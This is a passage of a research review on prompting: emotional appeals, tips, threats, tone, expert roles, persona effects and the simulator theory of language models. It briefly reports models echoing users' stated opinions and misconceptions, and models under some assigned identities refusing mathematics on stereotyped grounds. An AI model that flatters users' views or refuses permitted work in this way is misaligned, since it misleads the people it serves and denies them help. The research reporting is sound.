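Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, made the best-known case for phrases that urge a model to do well. They wrote 11 sentences based on psychological theories of motivation, such as "This is very important to my career", and added them to the ends of prompts. They called the method EmotionPrompt and tested it on six models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. The abstract reports relative improvements of 8% on 24 simple tasks and 115% on 21 harder ones from the BIG-Bench collection.

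The full results are less impressive. The scores below are averages over the six models with human-written prompts. On BIG-Bench, 0 means random guessing and 100 means expert performance.

| Prompt | Simple tasks, no examples | Simple tasks, five examples | BIG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.65 | 47.97 | 10.16 |
| Average of the 11 sentences | 51.98 | 50.02 | 10.61 |
| Best sentence for each task | 55.24 | 52.40 | 11.92 |

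When the prompt contained no examples, adding an emotional sentence raised the score on the simple tasks by a third of a point on average. Three of the six models, including GPT-4, did worse with it. Most of the improvement appears only in the last row, where the researchers picked the highest-scoring of the 11 sentences for each task. Picking the best of several prompts inflates the score even if none of them helps, as in the earlier example of a model that only guesses.

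Both headline figures come from these best scores. Li and colleagues had also added their sentences to prompts found by Zhou and colleagues' search method. Averaging the best sentences' relative gains across the human-written and machine-written prompts gives exactly 8% and 115%. The second figure is so large because the machine-written prompts scored only 2.39 on BIG-Bench by themselves and 7.47 with the best sentences added. With human-written prompts, the best sentences raised the BIG-Bench score by 17% and the average sentence by 4%.

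In a separate test, 106 people judged open-ended writing by GPT-4, and the emotional prompts raised the ratings by an average of 10.9%. Such appeals may affect the style and fullness of an essay more than the correctness of a short answer.

Tests of more recent models give little support to the idea. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, tested three open models on six sets of questions, adding a sentence before each question that expressed the user's happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise. The added sentence usually changed accuracy little. Its effects varied more on questions about social situations, where a person's feelings might be relevant. Saying "I am extremely angry" instead of "I am angry" made little further difference, and sentences written by volunteers gave the same general result as ones written by GPT-4o.

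The researchers got more reliable gains by training a small program to choose an emotion for each question, using records of which emotions had led to correct answers on similar questions. Emotional wording therefore changes some answers, but no single emotion is a good choice in general.

### Tips, orders and threats

Salinas and Morstatter included tips among the 24 prompt changes they tested because a social media post had suggested that offering a tip produced better responses. They added a sentence that either promised between $1 and $1,000 for a perfect response or said there would be no tip. The table gives accuracy over all 11 tasks for ChatGPT and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2.

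| Tip | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 41.8% | 57.7% | 65.0% | 78.6% |
| Refused | 35.3% | 55.2% | 63.1% | 78.0% |
| $1 | 52.0% | 57.9% | 62.1% | 78.2% |
| $10 | 52.6% | 56.1% | 61.0% | 78.3% |
| $100 | 50.6% | 54.0% | 59.0% | 78.2% |
| $1,000 | 47.8% | 52.0% | 56.9% | 78.1% |

The smallest model's accuracy rose about 10 points when the user offered a small tip and fell 6.5 points when the user refused to tip. But it also rose to 49.4% when the researchers turned the question into a command without mentioning payment, so much of the gain may have had nothing to do with the tip. The largest Llama model did worse with every offer, and the larger the offer, the worse it did. Refusing to tip lowered its accuracy less than promising a dollar did. ChatGPT's accuracy barely changed. This pattern is hard to explain as a desire for money,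 but it is at least compatible with learned associations.

The Wharton School researchers who retested step-by-step prompts had tested politeness first. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 graduate-level science questions. One version of the prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". They ran every question 100 times with each wording so they could see the effect on individual questions as well as the average.

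Wording greatly affected accuracy on some questions. GPT-4o answered one question correctly 61 percentage points more often with one wording, and another 63 points more often with the other. It answered each question 100 times with each wording, so random sampling can't explain gaps that large. Over all 198 questions, though, the differences nearly cancelled out. The only significant overall difference was for GPT-4o mini, which answered about 6% more of the questions correctly in a majority of runs when the prompt said "please".

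This may explain why so many people were sure that their favourite phrase worked. When a model is about equally likely to give different answers to a question, almost any change of wording can tip it towards one of them. A user who gets the right answer to such a question by adding "please" has seen a real, repeatable effect, but would be wrong to expect it on the next question, where "please" is about as likely to hurt as to help.

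Asking for a particular answer format had a more reliable effect. When Meincke and colleagues removed that request, the share of questions the models got right in all 100 runs fell by 9 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12 for GPT-4o mini. The share they got right most of the time did not change significantly, so the format request mainly made the models more consistent.

The group's third report, from August 2025, tested tips and threats, including Google co-founder Sergey Brin's remark that models tend to do better when threatened. Neither threats nor tips generally changed the average score significantly on graduate-level science questions or a harder version of the MMLU exam. Accuracy again rose on some questions and fell on others, and the researchers could not predict which questions would improve or worsen.

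### Two questions out of fifty

In October 2025, a small study called *Mind Your Tone* appeared to show that rude prompts get more accurate answers. Dobariya and Kumar (2025) used ChatGPT's research tool to write 50 multiple-choice questions and their answers, then put each question to GPT-4o in five tones. A very polite version asked "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?", while a very rude one began "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Accuracy rose steadily with rudeness, from 80.8% for the politest prompts to 84.8% for the rudest.

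GPT-4o got an average of 40.4 out of 50 questions right when the prompt was very polite and 42.4 when it was very rude, a difference of 4 percentage points. Dobariya and Kumar ran the test ten times in each tone, compared the ten pairs of scores, and found the difference highly statistically significant.

But repeating a test doesn't add questions to it. A pollster who asks the same 50 voters the same thing ten times learns very precisely what those 50 think, and very little more about the country. For a comparison of two tones, the uncertainty has two parts:

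variance of the measured difference = Q / n + R / (n × k),

where n is the number of questions and k is the number of runs. Q measures how much the true effect of tone varies from question to question, and R measures the random variation between runs of the same question. More runs shrink only the second part. However large k becomes, Q / n remains, and only more questions can reduce it. By treating the ten runs as their sample, Dobariya and Kumar left this part out.

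The Wharton results suggest that Q is large, since a change of tone can help one question and harm another by 60 points. Suppose that rudeness corrected the answers to two of the 50 questions in every run and affected no others. If tone has no general tendency to help or harm, each of the two was equally likely to favour either tone, so both would favour the same one half the time. Ten runs would confirm the effect on these two questions, but would not show which tone a third question would favour.

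The result did not hold even on the original questions. In February 2026 the same researchers ran them again, ten times in each tone, and reported the scores in a longer paper with the same main title, *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026).

| Tone | GPT-4o, 2025 | GPT-4o, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| Polite | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Neutral | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| Rude | 82.8% | 80.6% |
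| Very rude | 84.8% | 82.6% |

The steady rise had disappeared, and the gap between the two extremes had shrunk to 0.4 points. Dobariya and Kumar attributed most of the remaining variation to noise. OpenAI may have altered the model in the meantime, in which case advice based on the first result was out of date within months.

Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, had already tested the same kind of prefixes on 1,446 questions in six subjects, using GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. They also ran each question ten times, but averaged those runs before calculating the uncertainty across questions, so their estimate of uncertainty included the variation between questions. Rudeness caused a statistically significant drop in accuracy in some humanities subjects for the GPT and Llama models. When the researchers pooled the subjects, the effects of tone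 shrank and most were no longer statistically significant.

Dobariya and Kumar's longer paper also reports a larger test, with 570 questions from 57 subjects and two more tones, flattery and threats. Tone made a large difference to GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Both did worse with very rude prompts than with very polite ones, contrary to the original claim, and their lowest scores came from the two new tones. Compared with a neutral prompt, threats cut GPT-5-nano's accuracy from 82.4% to 71.2%, and flattery cut Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's from 70.9% to 60.5%. GPT-4o did slightly worse with threats and Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly better. The researchers suggested that tone might switch a model between modes of reasoning or set off its safety training, but said this was speculation.

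These large effects depended on the set-up. A few months later the pair ran a test with 570 questions drawn in the same way, but they worded the prefixes differently and added an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-5-nano then scored 86.9% with threats and 86.4% with a neutral prompt. Insults may affect a model less when it writes out its reasoning than when it must answer with a single letter.

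### Does rudeness save money?

The later study, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026), is mainly about cost. Companies usually charge for each token a model produces, so a prompt that makes answers longer also makes them more expensive. Across seven tones, accuracy varied by no more than 3 points for any of the four models, but answer length varied by up to 44.3%. The largest difference was in Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which averaged 2,195 tokens after a polite prompt and 1,222 after a neutral one.

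Kumar told Fortune that rude and threatening language produces shorter responses, while polite and flattering language produces longer ones (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, November 2026). The wording of the prompts suggests a simpler explanation: the models may have been following instructions about length, which a user could also give politely. The rude prefix told the model to answer immediately and not to "give any extra text", the very rude one asked for an answer without commentary, and the threatening one demanded an answer instantly. The polite prefix asked the model to consider the question carefully.

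Even with this advantage, rudeness did not always shorten the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote 35% more after the rude prompt than after the neutral one, which asked for a single letter. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rude prompt gave the shortest answers but also the lowest accuracy. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) reports instead that non-polite prompts led to more output and higher costs. A fair test would use the same request about length with each tone.

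### What developers advise

Companies that make the models have moved away from emphatic wording. In its April 2025 prompting guide for GPT-4.1, OpenAI said that capital letters, bribes and tips were generally unnecessary. It advised developers to start without them, and warned that the model might be too strict in following old prompts that contained them. Anthropic gave similar advice for Claude Opus 4.5 later that year. A developer who had written "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" for an older model could just say when to use it, because the stronger wording might make the new model use the tool too often.

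Both warnings make sense only if emphasis still has an effect. Instruction tuning teaches a model to follow the instructions in a prompt, and capital letters can indicate that one instruction should override the others. This information about the task can change the answer, for better or worse, without appealing to the model's motives.

According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Anthropic has since added a rule against sustained and needless abuse of its models, in a usage policy that took effect in November 2026.

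## Telling the model it is an expert

Prompting guides often advise users to start with a role, such as "You are an expert physicist". Unlike a tip or a threat, a role describes who is writing, which is useful information for a base model. Early users of GPT-3 relied on roles to control style and content. The advice remained common after chat models replaced base models for most users. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) traces one popular version to a Reddit guide for ChatGPT from June 2023. By then, many users expected a model given an expert role to answer more questions correctly.

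### Choosing the author

A base model continues text that many different people could have written. Reynolds and McDonell pointed out that its probabilities cover all the ways that anyone might continue a prompt, not the ways that one person would. Naming the author narrows the range. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors write 20% of the answers to a medical question online and are right 90% of the time, while everyone else is right 50% of the time. A model that reproduces this mixture is right

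0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 58%

of the time. If a line introducing a doctor raises the doctors' share to 80%, the figure becomes 82%. The line adds no medical knowledge, and it can't raise the figure above 90%, which is the best the model can do when it writes as a doctor.

Branwen found that naming an author in the prompt was enough to get a recognisable imitation from GPT-3. GPT-2 had no information about Branwen, who expected to have to fine-tune GPT-3, but a heading that began "A new essay by Gwern Branwen" produced what Branwen called an uncanny likeness. The same trick worked for the essayists Scott Alexander and Paul Graham. Branwen also warned that typos in a prompt could make the continuation worse, because they suggest a careless author.

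However, including a name in the prompt doesn't determine what kind of document the model will write. When Branwen asked GPT-3 for a summary of Harry Potter in the style of Ernest Hemingway, it could instead produce foul-mouthed reviews of twentieth-century literature.

Reynolds and McDonell described a more general method, the "memetic proxy", in which a well-known character or situation stands in for instructions that might take paragraphs to write out. A user with a moral question could ask the model to answer as Mahatma Gandhi, the novelist Ayn Rand or the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the name alone would bring in a set of values and assumptions.

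A familiar scene can have the same effect. Reynolds and McDonell warned that if a user told GPT-3 to be thorough, explain things simply and point out mistakes, it might write a comic dialogue in which the user is always wrong and the other speaker grows exasperated. They expected a conversation between a teacher and a student to be more reliable because it already implies the qualities the user wants. They published no comparison of the two prompts.

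Reynolds and McDonell scored one role in their translation test, a "masterful French translator" who "flawlessly translates the phrase into English". This prompt beat the plain colon prompt by three points on the smaller model but didn't beat it on the larger one. The gain may have come from the form of the sentence, since hardly anything except an English translation could follow it. They never tested the prompt without "masterful" and "flawlessly", so the scores don't show that describing the translator as skilled improved the translation.

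Another of their prompts, the "Expert Generator", left the choice of expert to GPT-3. It was a short story with gaps for GPT-3 to fill, in which the narrator types a question into a machine that finds the person best qualified to answer it, dead or alive, real or fictional. The narrator asks how humankind should ensure that artificial general intelligence is aligned, meaning that it acts as people intend, and the machine chooses Elon Musk. The narrator, who expected a philosopher or a computer scientist, is surprised and lists Musk's companies.

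The published example stops before Musk answers, so it doesn't show whether the method improves answers. It does reveal a weakness, because GPT-3 was predicting which name would appear in such a story, and a famous person's name may be more likely than a better-qualified person's.

### Does a role make answers more accurate?

Most of the formal tests used models that had already been further trained as assistants. For *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (2023), Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues gave questions from the MMLU exam to ChatGPT and to Vicuna-13B, a small open model. They asked each model which answer it would choose "if you were" a particular person. Both models did best as an expert in the exact subject, worse as an expert in a related subject, and worse still as an expert in an unrelated one.

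This shows that the role affected the answers, but not that an expert role improves on an ordinary prompt. Salewski and colleagues compared the experts with neutral roles such as "student" and "average person", but they didn't test a prompt without a role, which Luz de Araujo and colleagues criticised. With ChatGPT, the neutral roles did about as well as experts in related subjects. Much of the gap between right and wrong experts may therefore exist because the wrong role lowered the score.

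In *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023) did also test the model without a role, and they reported the largest gains. They gave ChatGPT a role suited to each task, such as an excellent mathematics teacher, and sampled several replies in which it accepted the role. They then put the role and the most immersive reply before every question. Accuracy rose on 10 of 12 benchmarks. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions with five possible answers, it rose from 53.5% to 63.8%.

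The largest gain was on a task that involves joining the last letters of several words, where giving ChatGPT the role of a teacher raised accuracy from 23.8% to 84.2%. This was mostly because ChatGPT explained its work one letter at a time as a teacher, but tended to answer immediately without a role. That difference has little to do with expertise. "Let's think step by step" also raised the score, to 53.2%. Kong and colleagues concluded that a role can act as an indirect request for a chain of thought.

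They also tried less suitable roles on AQuA and on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems.

| Role | AQuA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 75.3% |
| Mathematics teacher | 63.8% | 83.8% |
| Mathematician | 60.2% | 82.3% |
| Police officer | 59.8% | 82.3% |
| Farmer | 59.8% | 82.2% |
| Doctor | 56.3% | 74.4% |
| Writer | 55.5% | 82.0% |
| Careless student | 51.6% | 68.7% |
| Beginner at mathematics | 45.3% | 72.9% |

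AQuA's test set has 254 questions, so the mathematician prompt's lead over the police officer prompt was one question. The police officer prompt scored 6.3 points higher than the prompt without a role, more than half of the teacher prompt's gain. Most of the improvement therefore came from something the two prompts shared, perhaps the conversational set-up or the longer explanations it encouraged.

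Small changes in wording also affected the score. Adding "Let's dive into the world of mathematics and explore its wonders together!" to the teacher's reply raised it from 61.4% to 63.8%, a gain of six questions. The careless student and beginner roles both scored lower than no role, which is much easier to explain by what the roles mean.

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) ran a broader test, using factual questions, in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. The revised version of their paper covers nine open models from four families, 2,410 MMLU questions and 162 roles, ranging from lawyer and software engineer to mother and friend. None of the roles did significantly better than a prompt with no role, and some did worse.

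Matching the role to the subject helped only slightly. The lawyer role did better than the doctor role on law questions, but across all subjects matching roles had an average advantage of 0.4 percentage points, or about ten questions in 2,410.

When Zheng and colleagues picked the best role for each question after seeing the results, accuracy rose a great deal. But they found no good way to choose the role in advance. They tried matching roles to questions by similarity and training classifiers to predict the best role, but most of these methods were barely better than choosing at random. The gain from picking afterwards may therefore have been mostly luck.

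The Wharton group reached a similar conclusion in its fourth *Prompting Science Report* (December 2025). It tested six models on graduate-level science questions and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Assigning an expert role that matched the subject made no significant difference to accuracy, except with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Expert roles in the wrong subject made only marginal differences, while layperson, young child and toddler roles generally lowered accuracy.

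Expert roles do worse in some recent results. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, reported 71.6% accuracy on MMLU without a role, 68.0% with a very short expert role and 66.3% with a long one. They suggested, as a possible explanation, that a role shifts the model towards following instructions at the expense of recalling facts.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues found more mixed results across nine open models and 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, a role helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks. The most specific roles did best. Another model generated these to suit each question, such as an expert in Minoan civilisation rather than history. Each step towards a narrower speciality raised accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points.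 A role that specific may also give the model a clue about the question, which a general claim of expertise doesn't.

### The best of several roles

The most favourable recent study, *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), combined roles with step-by-step reasoning. It tested 20 models on seven benchmarks and compared each model's role prompts with two ordinary prompts, one of which included "Let's think step by step". The role prompts beat the better of the two ordinary prompts in about two-thirds of cases.

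But Khan and colleagues reported only the best role prompt for each model and benchmark. For each of the 15 open models, they tried two roles from a fixed list in three positions, which makes six role prompts against two ordinary ones. If all eight prompts were equally good, the highest score would still belong to a role prompt in

6 / 8 = 75%

of cases. Winning two-thirds of the time is therefore weak evidence that the roles helped. Khan and colleagues did no significance tests, and they cautioned against reading much into small differences.

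Their largest gain was on AQuA, where Gemma 3 12B rose from 23.2% with "Let's think step by step" to 67.3% with a role. The first score is barely above the 20% expected from guessing, yet the model solved more than 85% of the GSM8K word problems without a role. It probably could do much of the algebra and scored low on AQuA for some other reason, such as an answer format that the scoring program parsed incorrectly. On a set of elementary science questions, Gemma's score fell from 85.4% with a plain prompt to 51.4% with its best role.

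Some of the unsuitable roles produced equally odd scores. Gemma 2 9B got 3.9% on AQuA when told it was a poet. Random guessing would score higher, so most of the model's outputs probably contained no answer that the program could recognise.

Khan and colleagues also tested six models on three benchmarks with the word "expert" removed from the prompt, a comparison that was missing for the "masterful" translator. The score fell in 15 of the 18 cases, typically by about 2%, stayed the same in two and rose in one. Replacing "expert" with "amateur" lowered the score in all 18.

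The word "expert" may matter a little, but the comparison was biased in its favour. Khan and colleagues started from the prompts that had scored highest with "expert" in them. Those scores probably owed something to luck, so almost any change was likely to lower them. The larger drops for "amateur" are better evidence that the model responded to the word's meaning.

### Style, format and tone

A role has a clearer effect on writing that has no single correct answer. In another of Salewski and colleagues' experiments, the models described types of birds and cars in about 45 words, and an image-recognition model tried to match photographs to the descriptions. With ChatGPT, the matches were about twice as accurate when it played an ornithologist for the birds and a car mechanic for the cars as when it swapped the roles.

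Age made an even larger difference. When ChatGPT described cars as a two-year-old, about 4% of the matches were correct, compared with 54.9% when it wrote as a 20-year-old. In the younger roles it mentioned noises and wheel shapes, while in the older ones it gave details that distinguish one car from another. ChatGPT had the same knowledge in both cases, but the role affected how much of it ChatGPT included in its descriptions.

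Hu and colleagues tested expert roles on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended requests in eight categories. A language model graded the answers out of ten. Long expert roles raised the scores for writing, role-play, reasoning, extracting information and science, with the largest gain, 0.65 points, in extraction. They lowered the scores for coding by 0.65 points, humanities by 0.20 and mathematics by 0.10.

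One example, an email asking a supervisor for comments on a financial report, shows what the grader rewarded. Without a role, the model wrote a brief request and scored 7. With a writing role, it added a subject line, a polite opening and a numbered list of points for the supervisor to consider, and scored 9. Some supervisors might prefer the shorter email despite its lower score, but the role clearly changed the format and tone.

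The scores for each category are less certain than the general pattern. MT-Bench has only ten questions per category, so one answer can change the average a lot. On a question about rolling two dice, one model scored 9 without a role, but when told it was a mathematics expert, it miscounted the outcomes and scored 1.5. A drop that large lowers the model's average for the category by 0.75 points.

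Hu and colleagues argued that roles improve behaviour learned in later training, such as following a format, and damage knowledge learned in the initial training. This explanation fits the gains in writing and the losses on MMLU, but it fits the other categories less well, since science and reasoning improved while mathematics and coding got worse.

Roles can also change how cautious a model is. When Hu and colleagues gave models the role of a safety monitor, their refusal rate for harmful requests on one benchmark rose from 53.2% to 70.9%. This role was closer to an instruction than to a claim of expertise, because it specified what the model should watch for.

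### Stereotypes and stray details

A memetic proxy is useful because one name brings in many associations, but the user can't choose which ones. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) assigned ChatGPT a range of personas and analysed more than half a million outputs. Although they hadn't asked for abuse, some personas, including the boxer Muhammad Ali, made the outputs significantly more toxic, with the worst increasing toxicity as much as sixfold.

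Roles can weaken reasoning in a similar way. In *Bias Runs Deep* (2024), Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues gave four models 19 social identities, based on features such as race, religion and disability, and tested them on 24 sets of reasoning questions. With ChatGPT-3.5, 80% of the identities led to biased performance, and accuracy on some sets fell by more than 70%. Some responses were refusals, on the grounds that a person with the assigned identity couldn't do the mathematics. Yet the models rejected such stereotypes when asked about them directly. GPT-4 Turbo was the least biased of the four, but still showed bias with 42% of the identities.

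Even details with no obvious connection to the task can affect accuracy. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues told models that they had a certain name or favourite colour, accuracy on some tasks fell by almost 30 points. That was the result for the worst of 12 names or six colours, so a typical one would have a smaller effect, but these details also lowered accuracy significantly on average. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant details helped only the largest ones and made the smaller ones less accurate overall.

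Some of this could be ordinary sensitivity to wording. To test this, *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". In all seven models tested, the answers varied more between personas than between paraphrases. The content of a role therefore has its own effect, though it may not be the one the user wants.

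### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they compared the expert role with different things. Salewski and colleagues compared it with the role of a toddler or an expert in the wrong subject, which makes it look valuable. Zheng and colleagues compared it with a plain question, and against that baseline it usually makes little difference to factual accuracy.

The effect of a role also depends on the task. A role that leads the model to write out its steps, as in Kong and colleagues' tests, can help with problems that require working in steps, but not much with questions of fact. Newer models write out steps anyway, so such a role helps them less.

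The kind of model may matter most. In the earlier example, naming a doctor helped because the base model was imitating doctors only 20% of the time. Training as an assistant favours careful, informed answers from the start, and on one theory it gives the model a persona of its own. Suppose that an assistant already answers in the manner of a doctor 95% of the time. Its accuracy is then

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 88%,

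and even a perfect expert role could add only two points. A toddler role could still take away a great deal. This would explain why roles that imply ignorance lower scores so much more reliably than expert roles raise them. The explanation remains untested in this form, because hardly any of these studies compared a base model with the assistant built from it.

Reasoning models may respond differently. Hu and colleagues tested two models that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. Almost any role improved their scores for reasoning, coding and science, and an expert matched to the task helped no more than a random one. Hu and colleagues thought the extra text had prompted longer reasoning.

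Early prompt engineers were right that giving a model a role changes what it writes. A role is still a quick way to set the tone, vocabulary, level of detail or point of view. Asking the model to act as a teacher, for example, is an easy way to get a patient explanation. But the belief that calling a model an expert makes it more accurate has held up badly. Describing the task and the reader is usually a better way to get a correct answer.

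## The model as an imitator of many authors

Naming an author in the prompt could change how GPT-3 wrote. Early prompters thought this was because the model had no style of its own. It had learned to continue texts by millions of people, and the prompt influenced which of them it would imitate. This idea began as practical advice and grew into the simulator view, the theory that a language model imitates many possible authors and has no single character.

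### What a typo can do

Branwen's warning about typos follows from this view, since an accurate imitator should continue a careless writer's prompt carelessly. Reynolds and McDonell made the point more general. GPT-3, they wrote, resembles a "superposition of authors" more than a single one, so an ambiguous prompt can lead to continuations that contradict each other, as if different people had written them. In symbols,

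p(text | prompt) = Σ p(a | prompt) × p(text | a, prompt),

where the sum runs over every possible author a. This is Xie and colleagues' formula for in-context learning with authors in place of hidden concepts, so the likeliest authors of the prompt have the most influence on what comes next.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful writers produce 80% of the texts that begin like a certain prompt, and careless writers the other 20%. Careful writers answer a factual question correctly 90% of the time and careless ones 50% of the time. A model that imitates this mixture is right

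0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%

of the time. Now add a typo of a kind that appears in 2% of careful writers' sentences and 20% of careless writers' sentences. It is ten times as likely to come from a careless writer, so the odds on a careful one fall from 4 to 1 to 0.4 to 1, which is a probability of 28.6%. The model is now right

0.286 × 0.9 + 0.714 × 0.5 ≈ 61%

of the time, although it knows exactly as much as before.

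It takes about a dozen correct sentences to offset the evidence from one typo, because careless writers also get 80% of their sentences right. A careful writer, at 98%, is only 0.98 / 0.80 ≈ 1.2 times as likely to write a correct sentence.

A real model may not work like this. Plenty of accurate text on the web contains typos, and a model could learn to ignore them. The theory needs evidence that the quality of a prompt affects the quality of what follows, an effect called quality matching in this report.

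### Buggy code and bad answers

Quality matching is easier to test for in computer code, because a program can check whether the output is correct. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on public Python code. They expected Codex to continue confused code with more confused code, even when it could write better code.

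To test this, they took 30 short programming problems and wrote a solution to each with a subtle bug, such as a count that is off by one. These solutions usually ran but gave wrong answers. They then had Codex solve 158 problems, each preceded by three other problems with either correct or buggy solutions. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy solutions than after the correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. A comment telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little.

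Another possible explanation is that the strange prompts confused the model. Chen and colleagues thought this was unlikely to matter much, because they had chosen common kinds of bug and the training data contained plenty of poor code. They did not test prompts that were equally unusual but correct, which would have distinguished between the two explanations.

The trend with size is suggestive, since a model has to detect bugs, in some sense, before it can match them. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, classes the result as unwanted imitation. But it also reports that larger models still wrote more correct code than smaller ones, even after buggy examples. The gap may also widen partly because larger models have more correct answers to lose. If buggy examples reduce every model's correct answers by a fifth, a model that solves 5% of the problems drops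 by one percentage point and a model that solves 30% drops by six.

Other results with code fit the theory less well. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) describes tests in which the flaw was in the function that the model had to finish. On one set of problems, models solved between 41.1% and 54.9% at the first attempt when the code was correct, but only between 0.5% and 3.1% when it contained the flaw. Often the models had written the same continuation as they did for the correct code, and it no longer worked. This isn't quality matching, because a model that doesn't react to a bug isn't adjusting to a careless author. In other cases the output did change, but not in a way that got around the bug.

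Models can also produce good and bad code in different proportions from those in their training data. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) reports that code models tended to generate bugs more than fixes, even though they had seen fewer bugs than fixes in training. One possible reason is that many bugs are natural slips that look like ordinary code.

Outside programming, the best-known evidence concerns the user's identity. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic began prompts with a short biography in which the user stated or implied an opinion, then asked a question on that subject. On questions about philosophy and about research on language processing, the largest models gave the answer that matched the user's view more than 90% of the time. Models also endorsed common misconceptions more often when the user appeared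 less educated.

An imitator of web text might agree with a user and match the user's level because people often talk to others who agree with them, and a conversation tends to stay at one level. Models not trained on human preferences already matched users' opinions, which supports this explanation. But people also like answers that agree with them, so preference training can reward agreement too. Agreement in a finished assistant is therefore weak evidence that it is imitating anyone.

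A third test, by Stephanie Lin and colleagues, used questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) discusses this test. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, about 38% of the answers were truthful. Larger models did worse than small ones, as one would expect if larger models were better at reproducing popular beliefs. A prompt that attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who had deliberated carefully, raised the figure to 58%. A prompt full of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience lowered it to less than 20%. Neither prompt contained information about the test questions.

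The test counts a refusal to answer as truthful, so the professor may have scored higher partly because it declined more questions. Even so, scores ranged from under 20% to 58%, a far wider spread than most effects of expert roles on later assistants. The model tested was GPT-3, before it was turned into an assistant.

### From advice to theory

Andreas proposed that a language model infers what a text's author probably believes and wants, and that this inference affects what the model writes. Andreas used a toy encyclopedia to show how this could arise. One group of imaginary authors believed one set of statements, a second group believed another, and a third believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article contained ten statements by one author, with no label identifying the author's group.

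Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles. The encyclopedia as a whole was incoherent, but the network learned to keep each article consistent with one type of author. After five tokens, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to the average for the first group, the network wrote articles consistent with that group 89% of the time. The network had learned to represent authors without explicit information about them, and this representation controlled its output.

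The toy world had only three kinds of author, who did nothing but list facts. Andreas found partial representations of an author's state of mind in more realistic models. OpenAI researchers had trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews, and one of its units tracked whether a review was favourable. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write praise or complaints, respectively. Andreas described these representations as covering only narrow parts of an author's state of mind, well short of a general model of people.

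Three months earlier, in September 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus had named the theory in *Simulators*, which compared GPT to the laws of physics. The laws determine how a scene develops, but they have no goals, and they apply equally to a person, a rock and the weather. In the same way, the model is a rule for continuing text. The characters in the text, which janus called simulacra, can have goals that the model does not have. The model will continue a scene for a hero or a villain, and it will end the scene if such scenes end at that point.

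Researchers worried about AI safety had mostly imagined future systems as agents that pursue goals, genies that carry out orders, or oracles that answer questions. janus argued that GPT was none of these. An oracle should give true answers, for instance, but training had rewarded GPT for realistic text, which often includes people's mistakes. Scott Alexander brought the argument to a wider audience in *Janus' Simulators* (2023), published on Astral Codex Ten.

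janus also rejected the idea that GPT is an actor who wants to play its parts well. Such an actor might steer a conversation towards predictable subjects to make its job easier. Nothing in GPT's training would encourage this, because during that training the model never acted on its own predictions. It predicted the next token of a text that somebody else had already written, and the next text arrived regardless.

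The theory reached a scientific journal in 2023, when Nature published a paper by the cognitive scientist Murray Shanahan with McDonell and Reynolds, who wrote the 2021 paper on prompting. In the preprint, *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) recommended using the language of role-play to describe chatbots without treating them as people. They thought an improviser was a better comparison than an actor with a script, because the model doesn't settle on one character in advance. It keeps a range of characters open, and each new line of the conversation narrows the range.

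Shanahan and colleagues illustrated this with the game of 20 questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks questions about it, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. A person who had chosen an object at the start could not do that. They noted that a chatbot could avoid the problem by writing its choice in notes hidden from the user, and today's reasoning models have somewhere to write such notes.

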